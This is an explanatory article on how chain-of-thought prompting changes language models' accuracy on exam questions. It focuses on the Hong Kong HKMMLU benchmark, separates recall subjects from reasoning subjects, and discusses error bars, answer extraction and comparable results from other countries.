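# Chain-of-thought prompting on exam questions: its effect on recall and reasoning subjects

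## What is chain-of-thought prompting, and how is its effect on an exam score measured?

Chain-of-thought prompting gets a language model to write out intermediate steps before it gives its answer. Researchers at Google described it in 2022 for arithmetic word problems, where it more than doubled some scores, and evaluators have since tried it on exam questions of almost every kind. Scores in mathematics and calculation-heavy science tend to rise, while scores in history, law and local culture tend to stay flat or fall. The measured size of that difference depends a good deal on the exact prompts and on how a program marks the answers.

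A language model writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step, it computes how likely each possible next token is, given the prompt and everything it has written so far, then picks one and adds it to the text. Any intermediate result it writes down therefore becomes input for the tokens that follow. If the model writes the answer first, it has to get from the question to the answer in the computation for the first token.

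*Direct answering* means prompting a model to give only its final answer. A *chain of thought* (CoT) is text that a model writes before its final answer, intended to work towards that answer. *Zero-shot CoT* is an instruction to work step by step, with no solved example in the prompt. *One-shot CoT* adds one example question, with its reasoning and answer, before the same instruction.

### Three prompts on two exam questions

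Cao, Zhu and colleagues (2025) assembled 26,698 multiple-choice questions in 66 subjects for *Measuring Hong Kong Massive Multi-Task Language Understanding*. Many of the questions come from Hong Kong school exams and civic quizzes. Such collections are patterned on MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding), a widely used English benchmark with 57 subjects.

One question comes from the school-leaving exam in mathematics. A typist works for seven hours, averaging 63 words a minute over the first three hours and 56 over the last four. Is her average rate for the whole job 17, 35, 59 or 60 words a minute? The worked solution in the paper converts hours to minutes and gets 180 × 63 = 11,340 words for the first three hours and 240 × 56 = 13,440 for the last four. The total is 24,780 words in 420 minutes, or 59 a minute. Simply averaging 63 and 56 gives the wrong answer, 59.5, which is halfway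 between two of the options.

The other question is about Hong Kong history. CLP Power registered in Hong Kong in 1901 and opened its first power plant two years later. Was the plant in Mong Kok, Wan Chai, North Point or Hung Hom? The answer is Hung Hom, which can't be calculated from the date.

The typing question is a *reasoning item*, which takes several dependent steps to answer. The power-plant question is a *recall item*, which a single stored fact is enough to answer. Many questions fall in between. *Tracing Knowledge and Reasoning in LLMs* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) separates retrieval from reasoning by how much a model must transform the information it has, and treats the two as ends of a continuum because most tasks need both. The typing question, for example, also requires recalling what an average is.

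The table fits both items into the prompt templates that Cao and colleagues published.

| Prompt | Typing question | Power-plant question |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Direct answering | Question and options, with the instruction to output only a letter and no explanation. Correct output: C | The same instruction. Correct output: D |
| Zero-shot CoT | Question and options, with the instruction to analyse step by step and mark the chosen letter at the end. Output: the multiplications, the sum, the division, then C | The same instruction. Output: remarks on the company and the four sites, then a letter |
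| One-shot CoT | The zero-shot CoT prompt, preceded by another mathematics question with its reasoning and answer | The zero-shot CoT prompt, preceded by another Hong Kong history question with its reasoning and answer |

The prompts are otherwise nearly identical. Each opens with a short paragraph about Hong Kong and tells the model it is an expert in the subject, but only the direct version adds that the answer must be accurate. OpenAI's o3-mini model wrote out the reasoning for the solved examples, which cover one question per subject.

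The steps in a chain of thought differ a lot between recall and reasoning questions. The paper's sample output for a recall question, about which government bureau handles financial and treasury affairs, describes what each of four bureaus does. It is laid out like a worked solution, but no line depends on the one before. In the typing problem, by contrast, the division can't be done without the two products.

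One-shot CoT also adds two things to direct answering, an example and reasoning. To tell which one changed the score, an evaluator needs another run in which the example shows only its answer. Cao and colleagues ran this control.

### The first results, and the trouble with commonsense questions

*Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2022) introduced the method using prompts that contained solved examples, usually eight for arithmetic. The examples in the baseline prompt showed only questions and answers. Adding the reasoning to each example raised the score of PaLM, a Google model with 540 billion parameters, from 17.9% to 56.9% on GSM8K, a set of mathematics word problems.

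The improvement depended heavily on how many steps a problem needed. On problems with a single operation, PaLM scored 94.1% with or without a chain of thought, and OpenAI's GPT-3 fell from 90.9% to 88.8% with one. On MultiArith, where problems take several operations, GPT-3 rose from 33.8% to 91.7%. Most models with fewer than 10 billion parameters did worse with a chain of thought, often because they wrote fluent text that made no sense.

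Wei and colleagues also tested whether the reasoning steps themselves caused the improvement. LaMDA, another Google model, scored 6.5% on GSM8K with the baseline prompt and 14.3% with CoT. It scored 6.4% when it wrote a row of dots in place of the reasoning, and 6.1% when it gave its answer before the reasoning. So neither extra output alone nor reasoning written after the answer helped. The answer-first variant tested whether CoT prompts work only by helping the model recall relevant knowledge. That doesn't seem to explain the gain on these word problems, but the result is little evidence about history questions.

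In *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners*, Kojima, Gu and colleagues (2022) replaced the worked examples with one sentence, "Let's think step by step." With the same GPT-3 model (text-davinci-002), the sentence raised accuracy on MultiArith from 17.7% to 78.7%. On GSM8K, the model scored 40.7% with the sentence and 10.4% without it. The wording mattered, since on MultiArith "Let's think" reached only 57.5%, and "Don't think. Just feel." got 18.8%, about the same as no instruction. Eight worked examples still did better than the sentence, with 93.0% on MultiArith and 48.7% on GSM8K.

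All of these models are long out of date, but a dispute that began in the two papers has continued. Both papers tested CoT on commonsense questions, which require little or no calculation. CommonsenseQA includes questions such as where one would find a crowd of people. StrategyQA consists of yes-or-no questions that require combining facts, such as whether a pear would sink in water.

| Test | Source and model | Without steps | With CoT | Change in points |
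| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CommonsenseQA | Wei and colleagues, PaLM | 78.1% | 79.9% | +1.8 |
| CommonsenseQA | Wei and colleagues, GPT-3 | 79.5% | 73.5% | −6.0 |
| CommonsenseQA | Kojima and colleagues, GPT-3 | 68.8% | 64.6% | −4.2 |
| StrategyQA | Wei and colleagues, PaLM | 68.6% | 77.8% | +9.2 |
| StrategyQA | Wei and colleagues, GPT-3 | 65.9% | 65.4% | −0.5 |
| StrategyQA | Kojima and colleagues, GPT-3, first answer phrase | 12.7% | 54.8% | +42.1 |
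| StrategyQA | Kojima and colleagues, GPT-3, second answer phrase | 54.3% | 52.3% | −2.0 |

Wei and colleagues concluded from the PaLM results that chain-of-thought prompting can also help with commonsense questions, though they granted that the gain on CommonsenseQA was minimal and that GPT-3 did not benefit. Kojima and colleagues reported no gain, but argued that the score understated the method's value because many of the chains made sense even when the final choice was wrong. In one of their examples, the question is where a well-used toy car is likely to be. When the model answered directly, it chose "child's room", which matches the answer key. With chain-of-thought prompting, the model wrote that a toy car is likely to be in a child's room and that a child's room is in a house, then chose "house". The question is arguably flawed, but the chain still led the model away from the correct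 answer.

### Measuring the gain

The *CoT gain* is accuracy with chain of thought minus accuracy with direct answering on the same questions, in percentage points. It can be negative. (The results from Wei and colleagues in the table are close relatives of it, since their baseline also contained examples.)

The last two rows of the table show how much the gain can depend on the wording of the prompt. Both rows use the same model, questions and step-by-step instruction, but the phrase that asks for the final answer changes from "The answer (Yes or No) is" to "The answer is", with "Therefore" in front of either phrase when it follows reasoning. The gain falls from +42.1 to −2.0. Guessing would get about half of a set of yes-or-no questions right, so ignorance can hardly explain the direct score of 12.7%. Most of the direct outputs presumably contained no "yes" or "no" that the scoring program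 could detect.

*Answer extraction* is the automatic step that finds the chosen option in a model's output. It is easy when the output is a single letter and harder when the letter follows a page of reasoning that mentions all four options. Cao and colleagues searched the output with regular expressions, which are text-matching patterns. Kojima and colleagues fed the reasoning back to the model with a closing phrase such as "Therefore, among A through E, the answer is" and took the first capital letter from A to E that followed. An extraction rule that misses more answers under one prompt than under the other will change the measured gain, even if the model's answers are equally accurate under both.

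Chance can also affect the measured gain. Suppose a model answers 1,000 questions under both prompts. With CoT, 80 answers change from wrong to right, 50 change from right to wrong, and 870 are marked the same. The gain is (80 − 50) / 1,000, or 3.0 percentage points.

We can estimate the gain's uncertainty by giving each question a difference *d* of +1, −1 or 0. The mean of *d* is 0.03 and the mean of its square is 0.13, so the variance is 0.13 − 0.03² = 0.1291 and the standard deviation is about 0.36. The standard error is the standard deviation divided by the square root of the number of questions, which here is about 1.1 points. *Developing and Maintaining an Open-Source Repository of AI Evaluations* (2025) gives this formula for comparing two models. A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors either side of the 3-point gain, from 0.8 to 5.2 points, so the gain is probably real but its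 size is quite uncertain.

This calculation is *paired*, meaning that it compares the two answers to each question. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends pairing wherever practicable because it reduces the standard error without requiring more data. If an evaluator instead treated accuracies of 60% and 63% as scores on two unrelated sets of 1,000 questions, the standard error of the difference would be about 2.2 points, and the confidence interval would run from −1.3 to 7.3 points, which includes zero.

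Gains of a point or two are therefore doubtful on exams of ordinary length. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026) examined seven pairs of leaderboard results within two points of each other. Four paired tests all found no significant difference for six of the pairs and gave conflicting results for the seventh. These pairs compared models, but the arithmetic is the same for prompts. On an exam as long as the Hong Kong one, however, the rates of change in the example above would give a standard error of only about 0.2 points.

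Many models pick their tokens partly at random, so the same prompt can produce a right answer on one run and a wrong one on the next. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) found that this run-to-run noise is typically larger than the noise from the choice of questions. The 1.1 points already include both kinds of noise, and averaging several runs per question would reduce the run-to-run noise. Questions within a subject also resemble one another, so a score on 1,000 questions from ten subjects is a less certain measure of performance on exams in general than a score on 1,000 unrelated questions would be. Paquin and Jain (2026), in *What Does MMLU Actually Measure?*, put the effective sample size of MMLU closer to its 57 subjects than to its 14,042 questions.

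### What a subject label can and cannot tell

Benchmarks of this kind group their subjects into broad categories, usually STEM (science, technology, engineering and mathematics), social sciences, humanities and "other", and studies of CoT often report one gain per category. As a working hypothesis for MMLU, Paquin and Jain treat STEM subjects as reasoning and the rest as recall, but they note exceptions. College Biology is a STEM subject that takes a lot of recall, and Formal Logic is outside STEM though its questions require chains of inference. The name of another MMLU subject, Logical Fallacies, also suggests reasoning, but *Measuring AI Reasoning* (2026) uses one of its questions as an example of recall, because answering it mostly requires knowing the definition of an appeal to ignorance.

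The Hong Kong benchmark's categories are even looser. According to its subject list, 4,342 of its 6,158 STEM questions (about 70%) come from medicine, dentistry, optometry, pharmacy and veterinary science, and 822 (13%) come from mathematics, physics and statistics. The 159 questions on logical reasoning are in "other", alongside 2,201 on Hong Kong film and television. Even a chemistry question may involve no derivation. In one from the school-leaving exam, students must choose which of three statements about ethanol are true: it is flammable, it dissolves in water, and it is more volatile than water. All three are true, so a student who remembers them only has to pick the option that lists them all.

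## What happened when 20 models answered Hong Kong exam questions with and without written steps?

Cao and colleagues tested 20 language models on their Hong Kong benchmark, HKMMLU, in 2025. The average score was 57.0% with direct answering, 54.4% with zero-shot CoT and 53.9% with one-shot CoT. The small overall drop with CoT combines a slight rise in STEM with a larger fall in the humanities. It also averages over models that gained a lot and a few whose scores collapsed.

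### Questions, models and prompts

About 31% of the questions come from TMMLU+, a Taiwanese benchmark. Cao and colleagues left out its questions about Taiwan and converted the rest to the characters used in Hong Kong.

Some of the questions originally had a single written answer. GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet each converted a third of these to multiple choice by writing three wrong options per question. A manual check of 100 conversions per model found that about 97% were sound. All three models were also among the 20 tested, so each answered some questions whose wrong options it had written.

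Like DeepSeek-V3, the other 17 models have downloadable weights. They range from Google's Gemma-2-2B, with 2.6 billion parameters, to Mistral-Large, with 123 billion; DeepSeek-V3 has 685 billion. Newer models have since superseded them all. Claude 3.7 Sonnet retired on 19 February 2026, according to Anthropic's *Model deprecations* page. OpenAI (2026) set GPT-4o's removal from ChatGPT for the same month, and DeepSeek (2026) has moved on to V4-Pro. Cheng, Cheng and colleagues (2026) describe scores on many language- and country-specific benchmarks as nearly saturated in *CantoneseLLM v2*. The absolute scores on HKMMLU are therefore mostly of historical interest, but the differences between prompts still show how these 20 models responded to the same instruction.

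The prompts described earlier were in Traditional Chinese. Each subject had one solved example, so the more than 1,400 questions on Hong Kong party politics shared the same one.

### Category averages and individual models

The table gives the average accuracy of the 20 models in each category. The third column is the share of questions from the 23 subjects that Cao and colleagues label as specific to Hong Kong.

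| Category | Questions | Hong Kong-specific | Direct | Zero-shot CoT | One-shot CoT |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| STEM | 6,158 | 0% | 54.9% | 55.8% | 55.3% |
| Social sciences | 4,834 | 48% | 55.6% | 54.1% | 53.9% |
| Humanities | 8,904 | 84% | 59.3% | 54.3% | 53.8% |
| Other | 6,802 | 75% | 56.9% | 53.4% | 52.5% |
| All | 26,698 | 56% | 57.0% | 54.4% | 53.9% |

These question counts come from adding up the paper's list of subjects. A summary table in the same paper swaps the counts for the humanities and the social sciences, giving the humanities 4,834 questions and the social sciences 8,904. The subject list is correct, because weighting DeepSeek-V3's four direct scores by its counts gives the published overall score of 74.9%, while the swapped counts give 74.5%.

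Zero-shot CoT raised STEM scores by an average of 0.9 percentage points, but individual models ranged from a gain of 8.2 to a loss of 8.6. The next table lists all 20 models, ordered by their STEM gain from zero-shot CoT. The CoT columns show the change from direct answering in percentage points.

| Model | STEM, direct | Zero-shot CoT | One-shot CoT | Humanities, direct | Zero-shot CoT | One-shot CoT |
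| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GLM-4-9B | 42.8% | +8.2 | +8.4 | 53.4% | −3.3 | −1.1 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 74.3% | +7.4 | +4.3 | 63.0% | +4.3 | −4.3 |
| GPT-4o | 75.0% | +4.7 | +7.1 | 68.6% | +0.5 | −2.0 |
| Mistral-Small | 38.9% | +4.1 | +1.3 | 49.4% | −6.4 | −7.5 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 74.5% | +3.6 | +6.5 | 76.0% | −3.1 | −1.7 |
| Gemma-2-27B | 55.7% | +3.5 | +4.9 | 59.7% | −3.9 | −3.4 |
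| Llama-3-8B | 33.3% | +2.2 | +4.3 | 53.2% | −9.6 | −1.1 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 63.9% | +1.3 | +0.8 | 62.8% | −2.3 | −1.3 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 30.6% | +1.0 | −0.4 | 47.7% | −9.3 | −7.4 |
| Llama-3-70B | 59.7% | +0.6 | +2.7 | 61.0% | −3.4 | −1.0 |
| Yi-1.5-9B | 45.4% | +0.5 | 0.0 | 56.9% | −5.6 | −2.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 32.6% | +0.3 | −3.6 | 44.4% | −9.5 | −14.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 56.0% | 0.0 | +0.3 | 60.0% | −7.4 | −6.0 |
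| Qwen2.5-72B | 72.0% | −0.6 | −0.9 | 70.1% | −4.3 | −4.5 |
| Llama-3-Taiwan-70B | 73.6% | −0.8 | +0.8 | 66.3% | −3.8 | −2.3 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 42.5% | −1.0 | −0.7 | 54.1% | −12.2 | −9.3 |
| Yi-1.5-34B | 56.2% | −1.8 | −0.7 | 64.6% | −7.9 | −4.5 |
| Llama-3-Taiwan-8B | 47.4% | −1.9 | +0.9 | 56.6% | −3.5 | −2.8 |
| Mistral-Large | 63.8% | −4.6 | −12.1 | 59.5% | +0.4 | −11.4 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 60.5% | −8.6 | −17.3 | 58.8% | −9.3 | −21.9 |

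Zero-shot CoT raised the STEM score for 12 of the 20 models but the humanities score for only three, and two of those, GPT-4o and Mistral-Large, gained half a point or less. One-shot CoT also raised the STEM score for 12 models, though not quite the same 12, and raised the humanities score for none.

Zero-shot CoT raised the STEM score of DeepSeek-V3, the best model on the benchmark overall, from 74.5% to 78.1%, but lowered its humanities score from 76.0% to 72.9%. Its overall score changed little, from 74.9% to 74.1%. The solved example improved the CoT scores to 81.0% in STEM and 74.3% in the humanities, but the humanities score was still below the one for direct answering.

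CoT prompting favoured STEM over the humanities more consistently than it raised scores in either category. For 19 of the 20 models, zero-shot CoT changed the STEM score more favourably than the humanities score, by an average of 5.9 points. One-shot CoT did so for the same 19 models, by almost the same average, with Mistral-Large the exception both times. Even Llama-3.1-70B, whose scores fell sharply under both CoT prompts, lost slightly less in STEM.

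The paper gives no error bars for these scores. If answers changed as often as in the earlier worked example (8% from wrong to right and 5% from right to wrong), the standard error on 8,904 humanities questions would be about 0.4 points, so the half-point gains of GPT-4o and Mistral-Large could be noise. *HKMMLU Dataset*, the page that distributes the questions, gives another rough indication of the noise. Its direct-answering scores for the same 20 models differ from the paper's by up to a point.

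Zero-shot CoT raised STEM scores by more than a point for eight of the 20 models, lowered them by more than a point for four, and changed them by a point or less for the other eight. In the humanities, scores fell for 17 models, each time by more than two points. The evidence for a fall in the humanities is therefore much stronger than for a general rise in STEM, where only some models benefited. Those included the three with the highest overall scores: DeepSeek-V3, GPT-4o and, when it wrote out steps, Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

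With one-shot CoT, which adds an example to the instruction, 13 of the 20 models scored higher overall than they did with the instruction alone. The average overall score still fell by another half a point because large drops for Llama-3.1-70B, Mistral-Large, Claude and Llama-3.1-8B outweighed those improvements.

### Did the example help, or its reasoning?

In their control run, Cao and colleagues gave the models an example question with its correct letter but no reasoning. They still instructed the models to output only a letter.

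GPT-4o scored 75.0% in STEM with no example, 74.7% with an example question and answer, and 82.1% when the example also included reasoning. The example without reasoning lowered the STEM score for 17 of the 20 models, mostly by about a point or less, so the mere presence of an example doesn't explain the gains from one-shot CoT in STEM.

However, this control can't show that the reasoning in the example produced the gain. The model given that example also writes its own steps, and it might have done just as well without seeing the example's steps. The zero-shot CoT scores help separate the effect of seeing steps from the effect of writing them.

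| STEM accuracy | Direct | Plain example | Zero-shot CoT | One-shot CoT |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | 75.0% | 74.7% | 79.7% | 82.1% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 74.5% | 74.0% | 78.1% | 81.0% |
| GLM-4-9B | 42.8% | 38.8% | 51.0% | 51.2% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 74.3% | 74.1% | 81.7% | 78.6% |
| Average of 20 models | 54.9% | 54.4% | 55.8% | 55.3% |

GPT-4o gained 4.7 points from the instruction alone and another 2.4 when the reasoned example was added. DeepSeek-V3 gained 3.6 points from the instruction and another 2.9 with the example. GLM-4-9B got nearly all of its gain from the instruction, and Claude did worse with the example than without it.

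Cao and colleagues credit the one-shot results of DeepSeek-V3, GPT-4o and GLM-4-9B to the high quality of the reasoning example. That seems too strong, particularly for GLM-4-9B, where the example added 0.2 points. Adding the reasoned example to the instruction raised the STEM score for 11 of the 20 models and lowered it for the other nine. The experiment also did not compare good examples with poor ones, so it did not directly test whether quality mattered. A further run with a plain example followed by the instruction to write steps would have better isolated the value of the example's reasoning.

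Outside STEM, the models averaged 57.6% with direct answering, 57.3% with the plain example and 53.4% with the example that included reasoning. Like the STEM gain, the loss appeared only when the models wrote steps. Cao and colleagues say that only GPT-4o and GLM-4-9B scored higher outside STEM with one-shot CoT than with direct answering. But by their own figures Llama-3-70B also improved, from 59.0% to 59.9%, a larger gain than either of the others.

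### What the categories contain

In Cao and colleagues' subject list, only 13% of the STEM questions come from mathematics, physics and statistics, and about 70% come from medicine, pharmacy, optometry and related fields. The list therefore doesn't support their suggestion that written steps help in STEM because the category consists primarily of subjects such as mathematics and physics.

The largest STEM subject is basic medical science, with 1,020 questions. Four of the five samples on the dataset page test facts of anatomy or cell biology, such as which tissue has no blood vessels (cartilage) or which ligament stabilises the joint between the head of the radius and the ulna. The fifth requires working out the direction and net pressure of fluid flow from four pressures around a capillary. The fluid pressures push outwards with 32 − (−2) = 34 mmHg and the osmotic pressures pull inwards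 with 25 − 2 = 23 mmHg, so fluid leaves the capillary under a net pressure of 11 mmHg.

If written steps help mainly with questions like the fifth, the other questions lower the measured gain. GPT-4o gained 4.7 points on 6,158 questions, a net improvement of about 290 answers. If that whole improvement came from the 1,676 STEM questions outside biology and the medical subjects, the gain on them would be about 17 points, or 35 points if it came entirely from the 822 questions in mathematics, physics and statistics. These figures are hypothetical, and some of the improvement probably came from calculations in medical subjects, but a small average gain in "STEM" is compatible with a large one in mathematics.

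The humanities category is also unusual, because it mostly tests local facts rather than essay writing about literature or the analysis of historical sources. Hong Kong party politics, celebrities and human geography make up 44% of its questions. The category does include 412 questions on Hong Kong law, some of which may require applying a rule to a case.

The social sciences fall between the reasoning and recall subjects. About a quarter of their questions are in economics, accounting and finance, and nearly half are in Hong Kong's physical geography, transport and urban development. The results were correspondingly mixed, with five models gaining from zero-shot CoT and nine from one-shot CoT. Claude rose from 69.4% to 76.2% with zero-shot CoT, almost as much as in STEM.

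### A solved example that recalls very little

The example question for Hong Kong government and politics is what the Letters Patent, a constitutional document of the colonial period, mainly laid down. The correct answer is the structure and powers of the executive, legislature and judiciary, together with a separation of powers. The other options are trade relations with Britain; residents' rights and the criteria for citizenship; and borders and territorial disputes.

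The reasoning from o3-mini starts from the premise that constitutional documents usually define political institutions. It then rejects the trade option because trade belongs to economic policy, and the borders option because borders were not the document's main concern. It rejects the rights option because a constitution or a bill of rights would normally cover those. This reason is strange, because the model has just classed the Letters Patent as a constitutional document. The final step, on the historical background, repeats that the document regulated the colonial government.

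Apart from that, the explanation contains little about the Letters Patent. It gives no date and describes no provisions. Someone who had never heard of the document could also have inferred the right option from the word "constitutional". That is a reasonable way to take a multiple-choice exam, and it works here because the four options are different kinds of thing. It could mislead a model on the question about the first CLP power plant, where the options are four streets in different parts of Hong Kong and the one that sounds most suitable for a power plant, Electric Road in North Point, is wrong.

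The example therefore shows how to eliminate options by plausibility, but not how to recall facts that might settle the question, such as what the document established or which officials it empowered. The paper's next sample answer, about government bureaus, also needs little recall, because the question asks about financial and treasury affairs and the correct option is called the Financial Services and the Treasury Bureau.

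One-shot CoT did not raise any model's humanities score, but this is not strong evidence that no solved example could, because Cao and colleagues tried only one style of example, written by one model. An example that listed relevant facts before choosing an answer might have worked differently, but their experiment doesn't show whether it would.

### Missing local knowledge as an explanation

Cao and colleagues think the results were poor in the humanities and "other" because both categories contain more Hong Kong-specific knowledge, which they say "cannot be learned through reasoning if the models lack relevant knowledge". They interpret the lower accuracy of long chains in much the same way.

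There is good independent evidence that models of this period lacked some of that knowledge. In *HKCanto-Eval*, Cheng, Cheng and colleagues (2025) tested 23 models on 277 questions about Hong Kong culture, most of them written by the team and volunteers to cover what people learn by living there. Only two models knew the origin of Demae Itcho, a brand of instant noodles sold in Hong Kong, while 94% of the human participants did. The team also tested a version of Yi-1.5-34B that they had trained further on roughly 400 million tokens of Hong Kong-related text. It scored 72.5% on the cultural questions, against 67.7% for the original, but almost the same on English MMLU, so the original presumably lacked some local facts.

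The category results on HKMMLU also fit the explanation. The average change from zero-shot CoT was +0.9 points in STEM, −1.5 in the social sciences, −3.5 in "other" and −5.0 in the humanities, and the share of Hong Kong-specific questions rises in the same order. But STEM has no local questions and also contains most of the mathematics, so the same ranking could arise if written steps were useless for recall of any kind, local or not. Four category averages aren't enough to distinguish these possibilities.

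A more basic problem is that missing knowledge might explain why written steps didn't help, but not why scores fell. A model that doesn't know where a power plant stood has to guess with or without written steps, so its accuracy should stay about the same. Instead, the average humanities score fell by five points. This means that on at least five of every 100 humanities questions, an average model was marked right when it answered directly and wrong when it was asked for steps. Something else must have turned correct answers into wrong ones or made the marking program miss correct answers.

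The effect of the solved example supports the same conclusion. The example explains the Letters Patent and doesn't include facts such as which party won a particular seat. Yet adding it to the instruction raised the humanities score for 13 of the 20 models. Llama-3-8B went from 43.6% with zero-shot CoT to 52.1% with one-shot CoT, close to its 53.2% with direct answering. It recovered most of its loss without any new facts about the questions, so missing knowledge can't have caused that part of the loss. Perhaps the example showed the model how to lay out its answer or helped it reason more usefully.

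How much a model knew about Hong Kong also didn't reliably predict how zero-shot CoT affected its humanities score. The eight models with fewer than 10 billion parameters lost an average of 7.6 points in the humanities, against 3.3 for the other 12, which fits a link with knowledge because small models generally know less. But DeepSeek-V3 lost 3.1 points even though it had the highest direct score on the Hong Kong-specific subjects (75.1%) and roughly matched educated locals on a separate set of 100 such questions (57.0%, against an average of 57.9% for 24 people). Claude scored only 61.9% on the Hong Kong-specific subjects and gained 4.3 points in the humanities.

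Claude's gain is the most obvious problem for the explanation, but an unusually low starting score may account for part of it. With one plain example and no written steps, Claude's humanities score rose from 63.0% to 68.3%, above the 67.3% it reached with zero-shot CoT. It scored 66.7% with two plain examples, 63.8% with three and 68.8% with four, then fell sharply with five. GPT-4o's humanities score stayed within a point across the same prompts. Claude evidently had trouble with something in the direct prompt that had little to do with its knowledge of Hong Kong, and the instruction to write steps may have avoided that problem.

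The same can't be said of Claude's gain in "other", where three-quarters of the questions are about Hong Kong and the largest subject is local film and television. Zero-shot CoT raised Claude's score there from 62.1% to 66.6%, a net gain of about 300 correct answers, while plain examples never raised it above 62.8%. Either Claude knew more of these facts than its direct answers showed, or it used general knowledge to rule out wrong options, much as o3-mini did with the Letters Patent.

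## Do exams in other languages and professions show the same split?

Other exams mostly show the same split, if the split means only that written steps affect science scores more favorably than humanities scores. Four more benchmarks, from Taiwan, mainland China, South Korea and India, give scores for both kinds of subject with and without a chain of thought. They provide 23 usable pairings of a model with an exam. In 18 of these, the written steps helped science scores more than humanities scores, or hurt them less. But science scores fell in 13 of the 23, so it would be misleading to summarize the results as showing that CoT helps in science.

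### Chinese exams before 2025

*CMMLU* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) tested 18 models on Chinese questions ranging from engineering to the humanities. Cao and colleagues say the fall in their own averages was similar to the one in *CMMLU*. C-Eval, another Chinese benchmark from 2023, gave the same result, according to *E-EVAL* (Hou, Ao and colleagues, 2024). An overall average can't show a split between subjects, so two benchmarks from 2024 that give scores by category are more useful.

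Tam, Pai and colleagues (2024) built *TMMLU+*, the Taiwanese benchmark that supplied nearly a third of the Hong Kong questions. They gave three models five examples per subject, first with answers only and then with reasoning that GPT-4 had written and people had reviewed. The table gives the change in points from the first prompt to the second.

| Model | STEM | Social sciences | Humanities | Other |
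| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini Pro | +0.8 | −6.9 | −7.9 | −5.2 |
| Qwen-14B | −6.3 | −10.9 | −11.8 | −8.9 |
| GPT-3.5 | −12.6 | −18.2 | −14.0 | −16.7 |

Gemini Pro shows the familiar pattern: its score rose slightly in STEM and fell 7.9 points in the humanities. The other two models' scores fell sharply in every category. GPT-3.5 scored close to the 25% expected from guessing, even in science, where it got 30.2%. Tam and colleagues read the models' reasoning and attributed most of the errors to false beliefs about the world. That may describe the reasoning accurately, but the same false beliefs should also have hurt the answers given without reasoning steps. Such a large fall in every category looks at least partly like a formatting or marking problem.

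Hou and colleagues tested 15 models on 4,351 questions from Chinese primary, middle and high schools, taken mainly from homework and mock exams, which models were less likely to have seen in training. They divided the 23 subjects into arts and science, and compared prompts containing five examples with answers alone to prompts whose five examples also had explanations. One model, a version of EduChat, scored 14.4% without explanations, far below chance, and 38.1% with them. The answer-only prompt evidently didn't work properly for that model, so the averages here exclude it. For the other 14, adding explanations lowered scores by an average of 4.8 points in arts and 2.2 in science. None of them improved in arts, and four improved in science, by at most 1.3 points.

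According to the abstract, CoT is effective only for the challenging science subjects, and the discussion mentions middle-school and high-school mathematics in particular. The subject scores for five of the models are more mixed. The table shows how many points each model gained in mathematics when the examples included reasoning.

| School level | Qwen-72B | ERNIE-Bot 4.0 | Yi-34B | GPT-4 | ChatGLM3-6B |
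| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Primary | 0.0 | 0.0 | +7.8 | +2.0 | −6.8 |
| Middle | 0.0 | +4.1 | +9.3 | −0.6 | +10.5 |
| High | +0.8 | +2.4 | +4.0 | −14.8 | −7.2 |

Yi-34B shows the split most clearly. It gained in mathematics at every level, while its score in middle-school geography dropped from 95.6% to 78.8%. GPT-4, by contrast, fell from 43.0% to 28.2% in high-school mathematics. The zeros for Qwen-72B probably mean very little. It had exactly the same score under both prompts in 15 of the 23 subjects, which suggests that it wrote much the same response to both.

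### One exam in Japanese and English

Takayama and Frank (2025), in *Effectiveness of Zero-Shot-CoT in Japanese Prompts*, added "Let's think step by step", or its Japanese equivalent, to the end of each question and included no solved examples. They used MMLU in English and JMMLU, mostly translated MMLU questions, in Japanese.

| Model | Language | Without the instruction | With it | Change in points |
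| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-3.5 | Japanese | 52.8% | 46.9% | −5.9 |
| GPT-3.5 | English | 60.2% | 58.0% | −2.2 |
| GPT-4o-mini | Japanese | 66.6% | 33.2% | −33.4 |
| GPT-4o-mini | English | 68.2% | 25.8% | −42.4 |

The GPT-3.5 results look much like those from the Chinese exams. Elementary mathematics scores rose by 24.7 points in Japanese and 27.8 in English. In Japanese, scores fell most in international law, security studies, jurisprudence, moral disputes and virology, by up to 21.7 points. In English, they fell most in virology, US history, geography, government and politics, and college biology, by up to 17.8 points. The instruction raised scores in 13 subjects in English and eight in Japanese.

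The Japanese and English question sets differ, so these results don't establish that CoT works less well in Japanese. JMMLU includes Japan-specific subjects such as idioms, and Takayama and Frank used only the first 150 questions in each English subject to save money. The average fall in English was also not statistically significant.

The GPT-4o-mini results are much harder to believe, because its English score with the instruction is what blind guessing would produce. Takayama and Frank suggest that the newer model already reasons without being told to, so the instruction would be redundant or even disruptive. Redundancy could explain why the score didn't improve, but it is unlikely to explain a drop to chance.

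Answer extraction seems a more likely cause. The program pulled a letter from A to D out of the generated text, and the paper doesn't specify which letter counted when there were several. A rule that took the first capital A in a page of English reasoning, for instance, would often catch the article "A" or the start of a list of options, and would mark about a quarter of the answers correct. GPT-4o-mini improved only in college mathematics (+9.1 points) and abstract algebra (+6.1), both in Japanese. Its score on Japanese idioms fell by 62.6 points.

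### Korea, Turkey and India

*KMMLU* (2024) tested models on a hard subset of Korean exam questions, comparing prompts with five examples that gave only the answer to prompts with five that also showed the reasoning. With the reasoning examples, GPT-4 Turbo gained 2.3 points in STEM and 6.6 in applied science, but lost 13.7 in the humanities and social sciences. GPT-3.5 showed a similar but smaller split. Qwen-72B lost points in every category. HyperCLOVA X, from the Korean company Naver, gained in every category, including 9.6 points in the humanities and social sciences.

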